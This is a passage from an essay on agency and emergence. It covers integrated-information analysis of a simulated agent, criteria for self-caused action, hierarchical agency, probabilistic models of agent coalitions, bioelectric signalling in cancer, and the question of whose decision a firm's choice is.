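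### A simulated agent with 72 parts

Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020), in *A macro agent and its actions*, examined a complete but very small agent. In a computer simulation where blocks fall while drifting left or right, the agent has to catch blocks 3 or 6 units wide and avoid those 4 or 5 units wide. It has two sensors that detect a block overhead, three internal elements that all influence one another, and two motors. It responds correctly 97.7 per cent of the time. An artificial form of natural selection had produced this design in earlier work.

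For the new study, Albantakis and colleagues replaced each internal element and motor with a small circuit of 10 to 17 logic gates, so the fine description of the agent has 72 parts. Each circuit takes four fine steps to do what the original element did in one. The coarse description includes only each circuit's output at every fourth step.

They used integrated information theory, which Tononi developed as a theory of consciousness. Its central quantity, Φ, measures how much more a system constrains its own past and future states than its parts would if the system were cut at its weakest link. In the state they examined, the three internal elements had a Φ of 0.213 in the coarse description and 0.032 in the fine one. In the fine description, cutting the weakest link changed only what two gates specified, but in the coarse description it disturbed several relations among whole elements.

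They then asked what caused the agent to move left, which it does when one motor is on and the other is off. In the fine description, the first motor's output gate was on because two gates feeding it were on, and the second motor's was off because a gate feeding it was off. The causes were separate, and nothing in the previous fine step accounted for the combination. In the coarse description, the combination had its own cause, a joint state of one sensor and two internal elements. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that "move left" has a causal explanation as a single action only in the coarse description.

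This result is attractive because an action is more than a collection of simultaneous muscle twitches, but the contrast partly depends on how far back each description goes. One coarse step covers four fine ones, and when the team traced the fine causes further back, the outputs of the internal circuits played an outsized role. A fine account that covers several steps can therefore explain why the two motors acted together. The team also built the circuits to reproduce the coarse network, so it isn't surprising that this network describes them well. They could not check every possible grouping, and another might have a higher Φ.

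Φ doesn't indicate whether a system decides, either. A circuit whose signals run only forwards has a Φ of zero even if it compares two options and picks the better one, while two switches that only copy each other have a Φ above zero. The analysis doesn't address whether the block-catcher's internal elements compare moving left with moving right.

### Potter and Mitchell's eight criteria

Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell, who argued with Ellis that physics leaves the future open, think that no single measure will identify systems that cause their own actions. They propose eight criteria, which a system can meet to different degrees:

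| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy | a physical boundary, and work that keeps the system out of balance with its surroundings |
| Persistence | the system lasts by continually renewing its own organisation |
| Endogenous activity | some activity starts within the system and is not just a reaction |
| Holistic integration | the parts depend on one another too closely for any one of them to determine what the system does |
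| Low-level indeterminacy | the exact physical state does not fix the next one |
| Multiple realisability | many different fine states have the same effect |
| Historicity | evolution or learning has shaped how the system responds to its internal signals |
| Agent-level normativity | what happens is good or bad for the system as a whole |

Potter and Mitchell's criteria answer different objections to the claim that an agent causes its own behaviour. One objection is that the surroundings cause it, which endogenous activity rules out. Another is that some part inside the agent causes all of it, and here Potter and Mitchell appeal to integration. Even in *E. coli*, they point out, the state of the cell's metabolism alters how the chain from receptor to motor responds to sugar. Kim's objection is that the cause is the same whole under a finer description. Potter and Mitchell answer it with indeterminacy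 and multiple realisability together. A neuron fires if enough input arrives within a short period, and the exact timing of each impulse usually makes no difference, so the neuron responds to the coarse pattern.

History and normativity are supposed to explain why such patterns count as the agent's reasons. Sugar means something good to the bacterium because its ancestors survived by swimming towards sugar. Natural selection favours whatever helps the whole animal reproduce, so signals in the brain have meaning for the animal and not for its neurons.

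The criterion of indeterminacy seems unnecessary, because coarse states can be difference-makers in a deterministic system, as when states 1, 2 and 3 all lead to state 1. The argument from integration is also weaker than it looks, because pressing a car's accelerator usually makes the difference to its speed even though the speed also depends on the fuel, the tyres and the engine's temperature. A bacterium that formed by chance, identical to a real one in every molecule, would have no ancestors but would swim up the gradient just as well. History explains why the cell has its mechanism, which Potter and Mitchell distinguish from what triggers the mechanism at a given moment. It may give the cell's behaviour a purpose, but it isn't an additional cause acting while the cell swims.

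Together, though, the criteria exclude many systems that the measures include. A thermostat doesn't renew its own organisation, and nothing is good or bad for it. A bacterium meets most of the criteria. A neuron in a brain falls short mainly on normativity, because selection acts on the whole animal.

### Agents or anything that corrects errors?

Causal emergence covers far more than agents. Hoel writes in *Now published* that added error correction "just is what emergence is". A computer's memory chip corrects errors in this sense, because a wide range of voltages counts as a one and small disturbances don't turn a one into a zero. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of the field, gives statistical mechanics as a typical example, so the gas whose temperature was easily derived from its molecules would also qualify.

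Measurements on living things don't help much in identifying which of them decide. According to the review *Emergence* (2025), Brennan Klein and colleagues compared networks of interacting proteins in more than 1,800 species and generally found more causal emergence in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. This suggests that larger units are more informative in complex organisms, but not that those organisms are better at deciding. *Stentor*, a single cell, seems a better candidate for deciding than a moss, which has many cells.

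Error correction is no reason to favour the whole over its parts either. A strong enough input makes a neuron fire regardless of which of its noisy ion channels open. Hoel uses this as an example of a coarse cause. If being a coarse cause were enough for deciding, the neuron would decide and its channels would not. By the same reasoning, a memory chip would decide too.

Difference-making is more useful here if we ask about the coarse state that represents how the options compare. In the shopper, this might be the balance between two groups of brain cells, one for each cake. An experimenter could reverse which group is more active and see whether she takes the other cake. The experimenter could then change which cells fire within each group, keeping the totals the same, and see whether her choice stays the same. If both happen, the comparison caused the choice rather than the exact firing.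 The level of phosphate on CheY would pass a similar test as the cause of a bacterium's tumbles, but it represents a change in sugar, not the merits of running and tumbling. A neuron's voltage would pass as the cause of its firing, but whether it represents a comparison between options depends on what information the neuron's inputs carry.

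## If parts and whole are both agents, which of them decides?

Looking closely at an agent sometimes reveals smaller agents. A firm consists of people, a body contains cells that sense and respond, and a person can feel torn between a wish to sleep and a wish to finish a book. This reverses the zoom-in problem, because the close view seems to contain too many agents. When a firm signs a lease, the decision could belong to the firm, its director or both.

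People argue about whether a firm is an agent, though its members clearly are. With a person, who is clearly an agent, they argue instead about whether her drives are agents too.

### Kulveit's missing theory

Jan Kulveit leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group in Prague. In a conversation with Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), he used Dennett's intentional stance to identify agents. He speaks of "hierarchical agency" when the stance works for both a "superagent" and the "subagents" that make it up. A superagent need not be more powerful than its subagents. A university's tea society, for example, is much less powerful than any of its members.

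Game theory is the mathematics of how agents interact when each one's result depends on what the others do. Kulveit thinks it works well for agents on the same level, such as two people or two countries, but that nothing comparable describes how a whole and its parts act on each other. One of his examples is a cult whose members seem to have lost some of their agency to it, yet approve of what they are doing. Their preferences match the cult's, so an analysis that starts from those preferences would show no conflict. Game theory usually takes the players' preferences as given, whereas a cult works by changing them. Similarly, a corporation may want its employees to be more loyal, which is a goal about its employees' goals.

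Kulveit's post *Hierarchical Agency* sets out what a theory would need. It should use the same type of mathematical object for agents at every level, those objects should have something like goals, and the theory should be rich enough to describe real conflicts between levels. He finds that existing theories each fall short:

- Social choice theory studies how votes or preferences combine into a collective result. It describes how parts affect the whole, but the result is usually something like a contract, not another agent. It also has no easy way to express a corporation's wish for loyal employees.
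- Cartesian frames, which Scott Garrabrant and others developed, are a flexible way of dividing a situation into an agent and its environment. They represent what an agent can do but not what it wants, so they can't express the cult's wish either.
- Markets do better, because traders affect the market and the market affects traders. Some models of reasoning treat a mind as an auction in which simple sub-agents bid to control the next action. But bidding is all these sub-agents can do, while people in a firm also talk, give advice and make private deals.

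The demand for one type of object at every level is the most questionable part of this. A firm may be a different sort of thing from a person, and a theory that covers both might explain little about either. The free energy principle already describes blankets within blankets in the same terms at every scale, but it doesn't explain what it is for a cult to want more devoted members. Kulveit still considers active inference a promising starting point, because it expresses both goals and perceptions as beliefs and allows levels to influence each other. He doesn't claim to have the theory yet. He compares the present to the time before game theory, when people knew a lot about threats and cooperation from war and board games but had no mathematics for them.

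A review beneath Kulveit's post suggests a test of when several agents make up one. A choice counts as intended if some combination of beliefs and preferences would make it the single best choice. Suppose two players can each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin. If both toss, each player can intend her own toss, because a player who expects her opponent to anticipate any definite choice does best by being unpredictable. But the pair can't intend the two tosses together. They produce each of the four possible results a quarter of the time, and the average value of those results to the pair can't exceed the value of the best one, so the pair could do at least as well by choosing that result directly. If both players choose heads, a shared preference for two heads would explain the joint choice. On this test, two agents acting at the same time may or may not form a third.

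### From active inference to coalitions

Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher, has been looking for a "scale-free" theory of agency, which would apply in the same form to a drive, a person and a group. He starts from active inference, in which an agent's preferences are predictions that it acts to fulfil. If an agent is just a set of probabilities for different outcomes, forming a coalition means combining several sets of probabilities into one, a problem statisticians have studied for decades.

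Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, work this out. They have artificial neural networks in mind, but their theorems apply to anything that one can describe by probabilities. If agents 1 to n give outcome o the probabilities P₁(o) to Pₙ(o), the composite agent gives it

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z.

The weights β add up to 1 and determine each member's influence, and Z makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1. The composite is therefore a set of probabilities like each of its members, as Kulveit wanted. Multiplying also gives each member something like a veto, because an outcome to which one member assigns a probability near zero gets a low probability in the group.

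An agent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability that it gave to that outcome. Its gain from joining is

(average of ln Pᵢ under P) − (average of ln Pᵢ under Pᵢ).

Suppose two partners run a bakery. Both expect, and therefore want, to make mostly bread. One also has a slight leaning towards cakes and the other towards pies. With equal weights, the probabilities are:

| | Bread | Cakes | Pies | Each partner's average welfare |
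|---|---|---|---|---|
| First partner alone | 90% | 9% | 1% | −0.358 |
| Second partner alone | 90% | 1% | 9% | −0.358 |
| Composite, by multiplying | 93.8% | 3.1% | 3.1% | −0.318 |
| Composite, by averaging | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.445 |

Both partners gain 0.040 from the first kind of composite, because multiplying strengthens what they agree about. Averaging leaves both worse off, because it amounts to tossing a coin to decide which partner runs the bakery, and each loses more when the other wins than she gains by winning. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never benefit some members without harming others, because a member can gain only if the group is less uncertain than she is, and averaging makes the group at least as uncertain as its members are on average.

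With only two outcomes, even multiplying can't benefit both partners if they differ. Suppose the options are bread and cakes, and one partner gives bread 90 per cent while the other gives it 60. The composite gives it about 79 per cent. Both prefer bread, so the partner who started at 60 gains and the one who started at 90 loses. If they preferred different products, any compromise would move both away from what they wanted. A third outcome makes it possible for everyone to gain, as in the bakery, but doesn't guarantee it. Some sets of agents are so badly matched that at least one loses whatever the weights.

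In these theorems, "gain" means being better off in a group than carrying on as before. The first partner could raise her welfare to −0.105 without a partner, by making bread every day. But people usually form firms to do what they can't do alone. Similarly, a cell that joins a body gets a supply of oxygen, which nothing in the formula represents.

The theory does capture one of the conflicts between levels that interest Kulveit. Lee and colleagues prove that a member can gain from joining a group while a part of that member loses. Suppose the first partner is made up of two equally strong drives, one that gives cakes and bread equal probability and one that gives cakes only 1 per cent. Multiplying their probabilities gives exactly hers. She gains 0.040 from the partnership, but by the same measure her two drives lose 0.116 and 0.190. Whether the partnership is beneficial therefore depends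 on whose welfare one counts, and there is no mathematical reason in the theory to prefer one level.

Being able to split a system into sub-agents doesn't show that those sub-agents exist. Lee and colleagues prove that anything with a set of probabilities can be split into any number of different sub-agents. A molecule that spends 73.1 per cent of its time in its lower-energy shape is, mathematically, an equal coalition of one sub-agent that gives that shape 88.1 per cent and another that gives it 50 per cent, but neither sub-agent need correspond to anything inside the molecule.

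The same caution applies to their main example, a language model that developers train to be kinder. The mathematics of the pool implies that if training strengthens a friendly "persona" but keeps the model's overall behaviour nearly the same, and no other friendly persona weakens, a hostile one must grow stronger to compensate. Lee and colleagues say that "persona" is only a convenient name for a component of the probability model, which may not match any identifiable mechanism in the network.

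### Cells with larger and smaller goals

Cells are a better test, because we can identify them without a theory of agency. When a salamander loses a leg, the cells near the wound multiply and rebuild it, stopping when the leg is complete. Michael Levin uses this example in *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* (2024) to argue that a group of cells can have a goal that none of its members has. In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019), he proposes defining an individual by its goals and measuring it by the most distant events, in space and time, that it can detect and try to regulate. This range is smaller for a tick, which deals with what is next to it now, than for a person, who may worry about the next century.

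Levin argues that cells acquire larger goals by sharing information. Many neighbouring cells are joined by gap junctions, channels that let small molecules and electric charge pass directly from the inside of one cell to the next. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* gives the example of an injury causing a surge of calcium in one cell. When the calcium spreads to neighbouring cells, nothing about it indicates where it came from, so each neighbour is in the same state as if it had been injured itself. Levin concludes that cells in a body are as selfish as bacteria, but that the self they serve is larger.

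Cancer would then occur when that self shrinks. A cell that loses contact with its neighbours goes back to looking after itself, and treats the rest of the body as surroundings to exploit. Its goals also become shorter-term. Healthy cells help to maintain a body for decades, but cancer cells may kill it, and themselves, within a year. Levin's account predicts that breaking communication between cells can trigger cancer and that restoring it can suppress cancer. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) he still presents the account as a hypothesis.

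Some evidence supports it. *Gap Junction–Mediated Communication in Melanoma* (2026) reports that Loewenstein and Kanno found in 1966 that liver cancer cells lacked the electrical coupling of normal liver cells. According to *A Convergence Model of Bioelectric, Gap Junctional, and Hippo–YAP Signalling* (2026), cells communicate substantially less through gap junctions in most cancers of epithelial tissue, which covers the body's surfaces and lines its organs.

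In *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range* (2014), Chernet and Levin tested whether distant cells can affect a tumour. They injected frog embryos at the 16-cell stage with genetic instructions for a protein that causes tumour-like growths. In some embryos, they also injected a distant cell with instructions for a potassium channel, which makes the inside of a cell more negative. When they used the cancer-causing gene Gli1, the extra channel reduced the number of embryos with growths by 29.4 per cent, so if 50 embryos in 100 would otherwise have had growths, about 35 would still have them. In a separate test with the gene KRAS, they changed the voltage by raising the embryos in water with extra chloride, and growths became 37.5 per cent less common.

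These results show that a cancer-causing gene does not determine a cell's fate by itself, and that the electrical state of distant tissue matters. Chernet and Levin traced the effect to butyrate, a small molecule that bacteria in the embryo probably produce and that influences which genes are active. A chemical can slow the growth of cells without giving them a larger goal, so the results don't show that the distant cells brought the abnormal ones back to working towards a shared goal.

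*Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos* (Chernet, Fields and Levin, 2015) tested the account more directly by interfering with the gap junctions themselves, and the results went against its simple version. If cells become cancerous because they are cut off, blocking the junctions should produce more tumours, but it produced fewer. Blocking junctions within the tumour reduced tumour incidence by 6.6 per cent, and blocking them only in tissue further away reduced it by 15.8 per cent. Adding junctions that stay open, either outside the tumour or throughout the embryo, raised incidence by 6.4 to 11.4 per cent. The tumours weren't isolated to begin with, since dye passed from tumour to host in all five embryos checked. Chernet and colleagues called the effect of blocking unexpected, and suggested that tumour suppression may require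 particular patterns of isolation.

In *Cancer*, a review of research on the electrical properties of tumours, Desoyer, Šupe and colleagues (2026) also describe tumours as electrically coupled systems. In breast cancer models, waves of electrical activity spread between cells, but not in healthy tissue. Cancer cells may therefore leave one group and form another. Filan had suggested something similar to Kulveit, who described cancer as a part of the body breaking its contract with the rest. Levin's framework can accommodate this regrouping because it allows selves of intermediate size, but the regrouping would make the amount of coupling a poor guide to whose goals a cell serves.

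Even if Levin is right about goals and groups of cells pass his test for agency, it would not follow that they make decisions. The salamander's cells restore a leg much as a thermostat restores a temperature, though far more impressively. Nobody has shown that they compare one way of rebuilding the leg with another.

### Are drives agents at all?

Some critics think it is a mistake to describe a mind as a group of agents. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky popularised the idea, and they say it is still much more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. They accept that a mind can be described this way, but think that calling parts of the brain agents adds little to saying that those parts have different abilities and tendencies. Filan also told Kulveit that he wasn't sure he accepted this picture of human psychology.

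Kulveit's evidence is partly introspective. He thinks some people run an "internal dictatorship", in which one set of motives suppresses the rest, while others find compromises that satisfy most of their desires. But someone who suppresses a wish may just give it little weight, which a single agent with several preferences can do.

The multi-agent description is useful only if it predicts something that the simpler one doesn't. Suppose a man sets an alarm for six and switches it off when it rings. The simpler description is that he values sleep more in the morning than he did in the evening. Now suppose he puts the clock out of reach, and over the next few weeks he forgets to set it, stays up so late that he sleeps through it, and becomes convinced that early rising is unhealthy. It would start to be useful to treat the wish for sleep as an agent with a goal if blocking one route to a longer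 sleep reliably opened another, but not if these were unrelated lapses.

The critics are probably right about most drives, since ordinary conflicts of motive don't show this kind of resourcefulness. Their objection is weaker for cells and hardly applies to the members of a firm, whose separate aims and knowledge often help predict what the firm will do.

### Who chose the northern shop?

A firm is also the easiest case for telling whose decision an event was, because its members can clearly make decisions. Suppose a company opens a shop in the north of a city when it could have chosen the south. The opening counts as someone's decision if something in them represented both sites, and if a realistic change in how the sites compared would have led to the shop opening in the south instead. The same condition applies to the company, whose files and procedures serve as its memory.

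| How the company came to open in the north | What compared the sites | Whose decision? |
|---|---|---|
| The owner studies both sites and tells the staff to open in the north | the owner | a part's |
| Each of two offices estimates the profit from one site, and a fixed rule selects the higher figure | the company's procedure | the whole's |
| A director prefers the north, and the company's own review could have overruled her | the director and the company | both |
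| Managers hire staff wherever they are busy, until a northern stall has become a shop | nothing | neither |

In the owner's case, only the owner compared the sites, and nothing else in the company could have changed the result. The company carried out the owner's choice, much as a person's hand picks up the cake that the person has chosen. People would still say that the company decided, and for legal purposes they would be right.

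With the two offices, by contrast, the company chooses the site and no employee does. Suppose the northern office forecasts a profit of 150,000 and the southern office 130,000, and neither sees the other's figure. Every employee has made some decisions, such as how to estimate rents, but none has chosen the north over the south. Nor has the person who wrote the rule. She decided how the company would choose without knowing which site would win, and under the same rule the company would have chosen the south if the southern office had forecast 160,000. Levin makes a similar point about a rat that learns to press a lever for food. No single cell both touched the lever and received the food, so the link between them belongs to the rat.

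The director's case shows that one event can be a decision at two levels. She would have chosen the south if she had thought it better. The company would have chosen the south, whatever she thought, if its accountants had found the northern lease too expensive. The two decisions are compatible because the company's comparison includes hers and adds information she lacked. If the review were a formality that approved everything, the decision would be hers alone.

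In the last case, each manager decided to hire someone, and the hiring led to a shop opening. No manager or procedure compared a northern shop with a southern one. Outsiders might still find it useful to say that the company had "moved north", and might even predict its next steps by treating this as a strategy. The company would then look like an agent, but opening the shop still wouldn't have been a decision.

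The condition also helps with Kulveit's cult. Suppose a member hands over her savings. If she would have kept them on learning that the leader was a fraud, the gift is her decision, even if the cult planned it too. If nothing she could learn would have changed what she did, she is like the shopper whose obsession leaves her only one cake to choose, and any decision was made elsewhere in the cult. She approves of the gift in both cases, so her approval doesn't distinguish them. In the second case she has lost the ability to respond to reasons against giving, and a list of what she wants would not show that.
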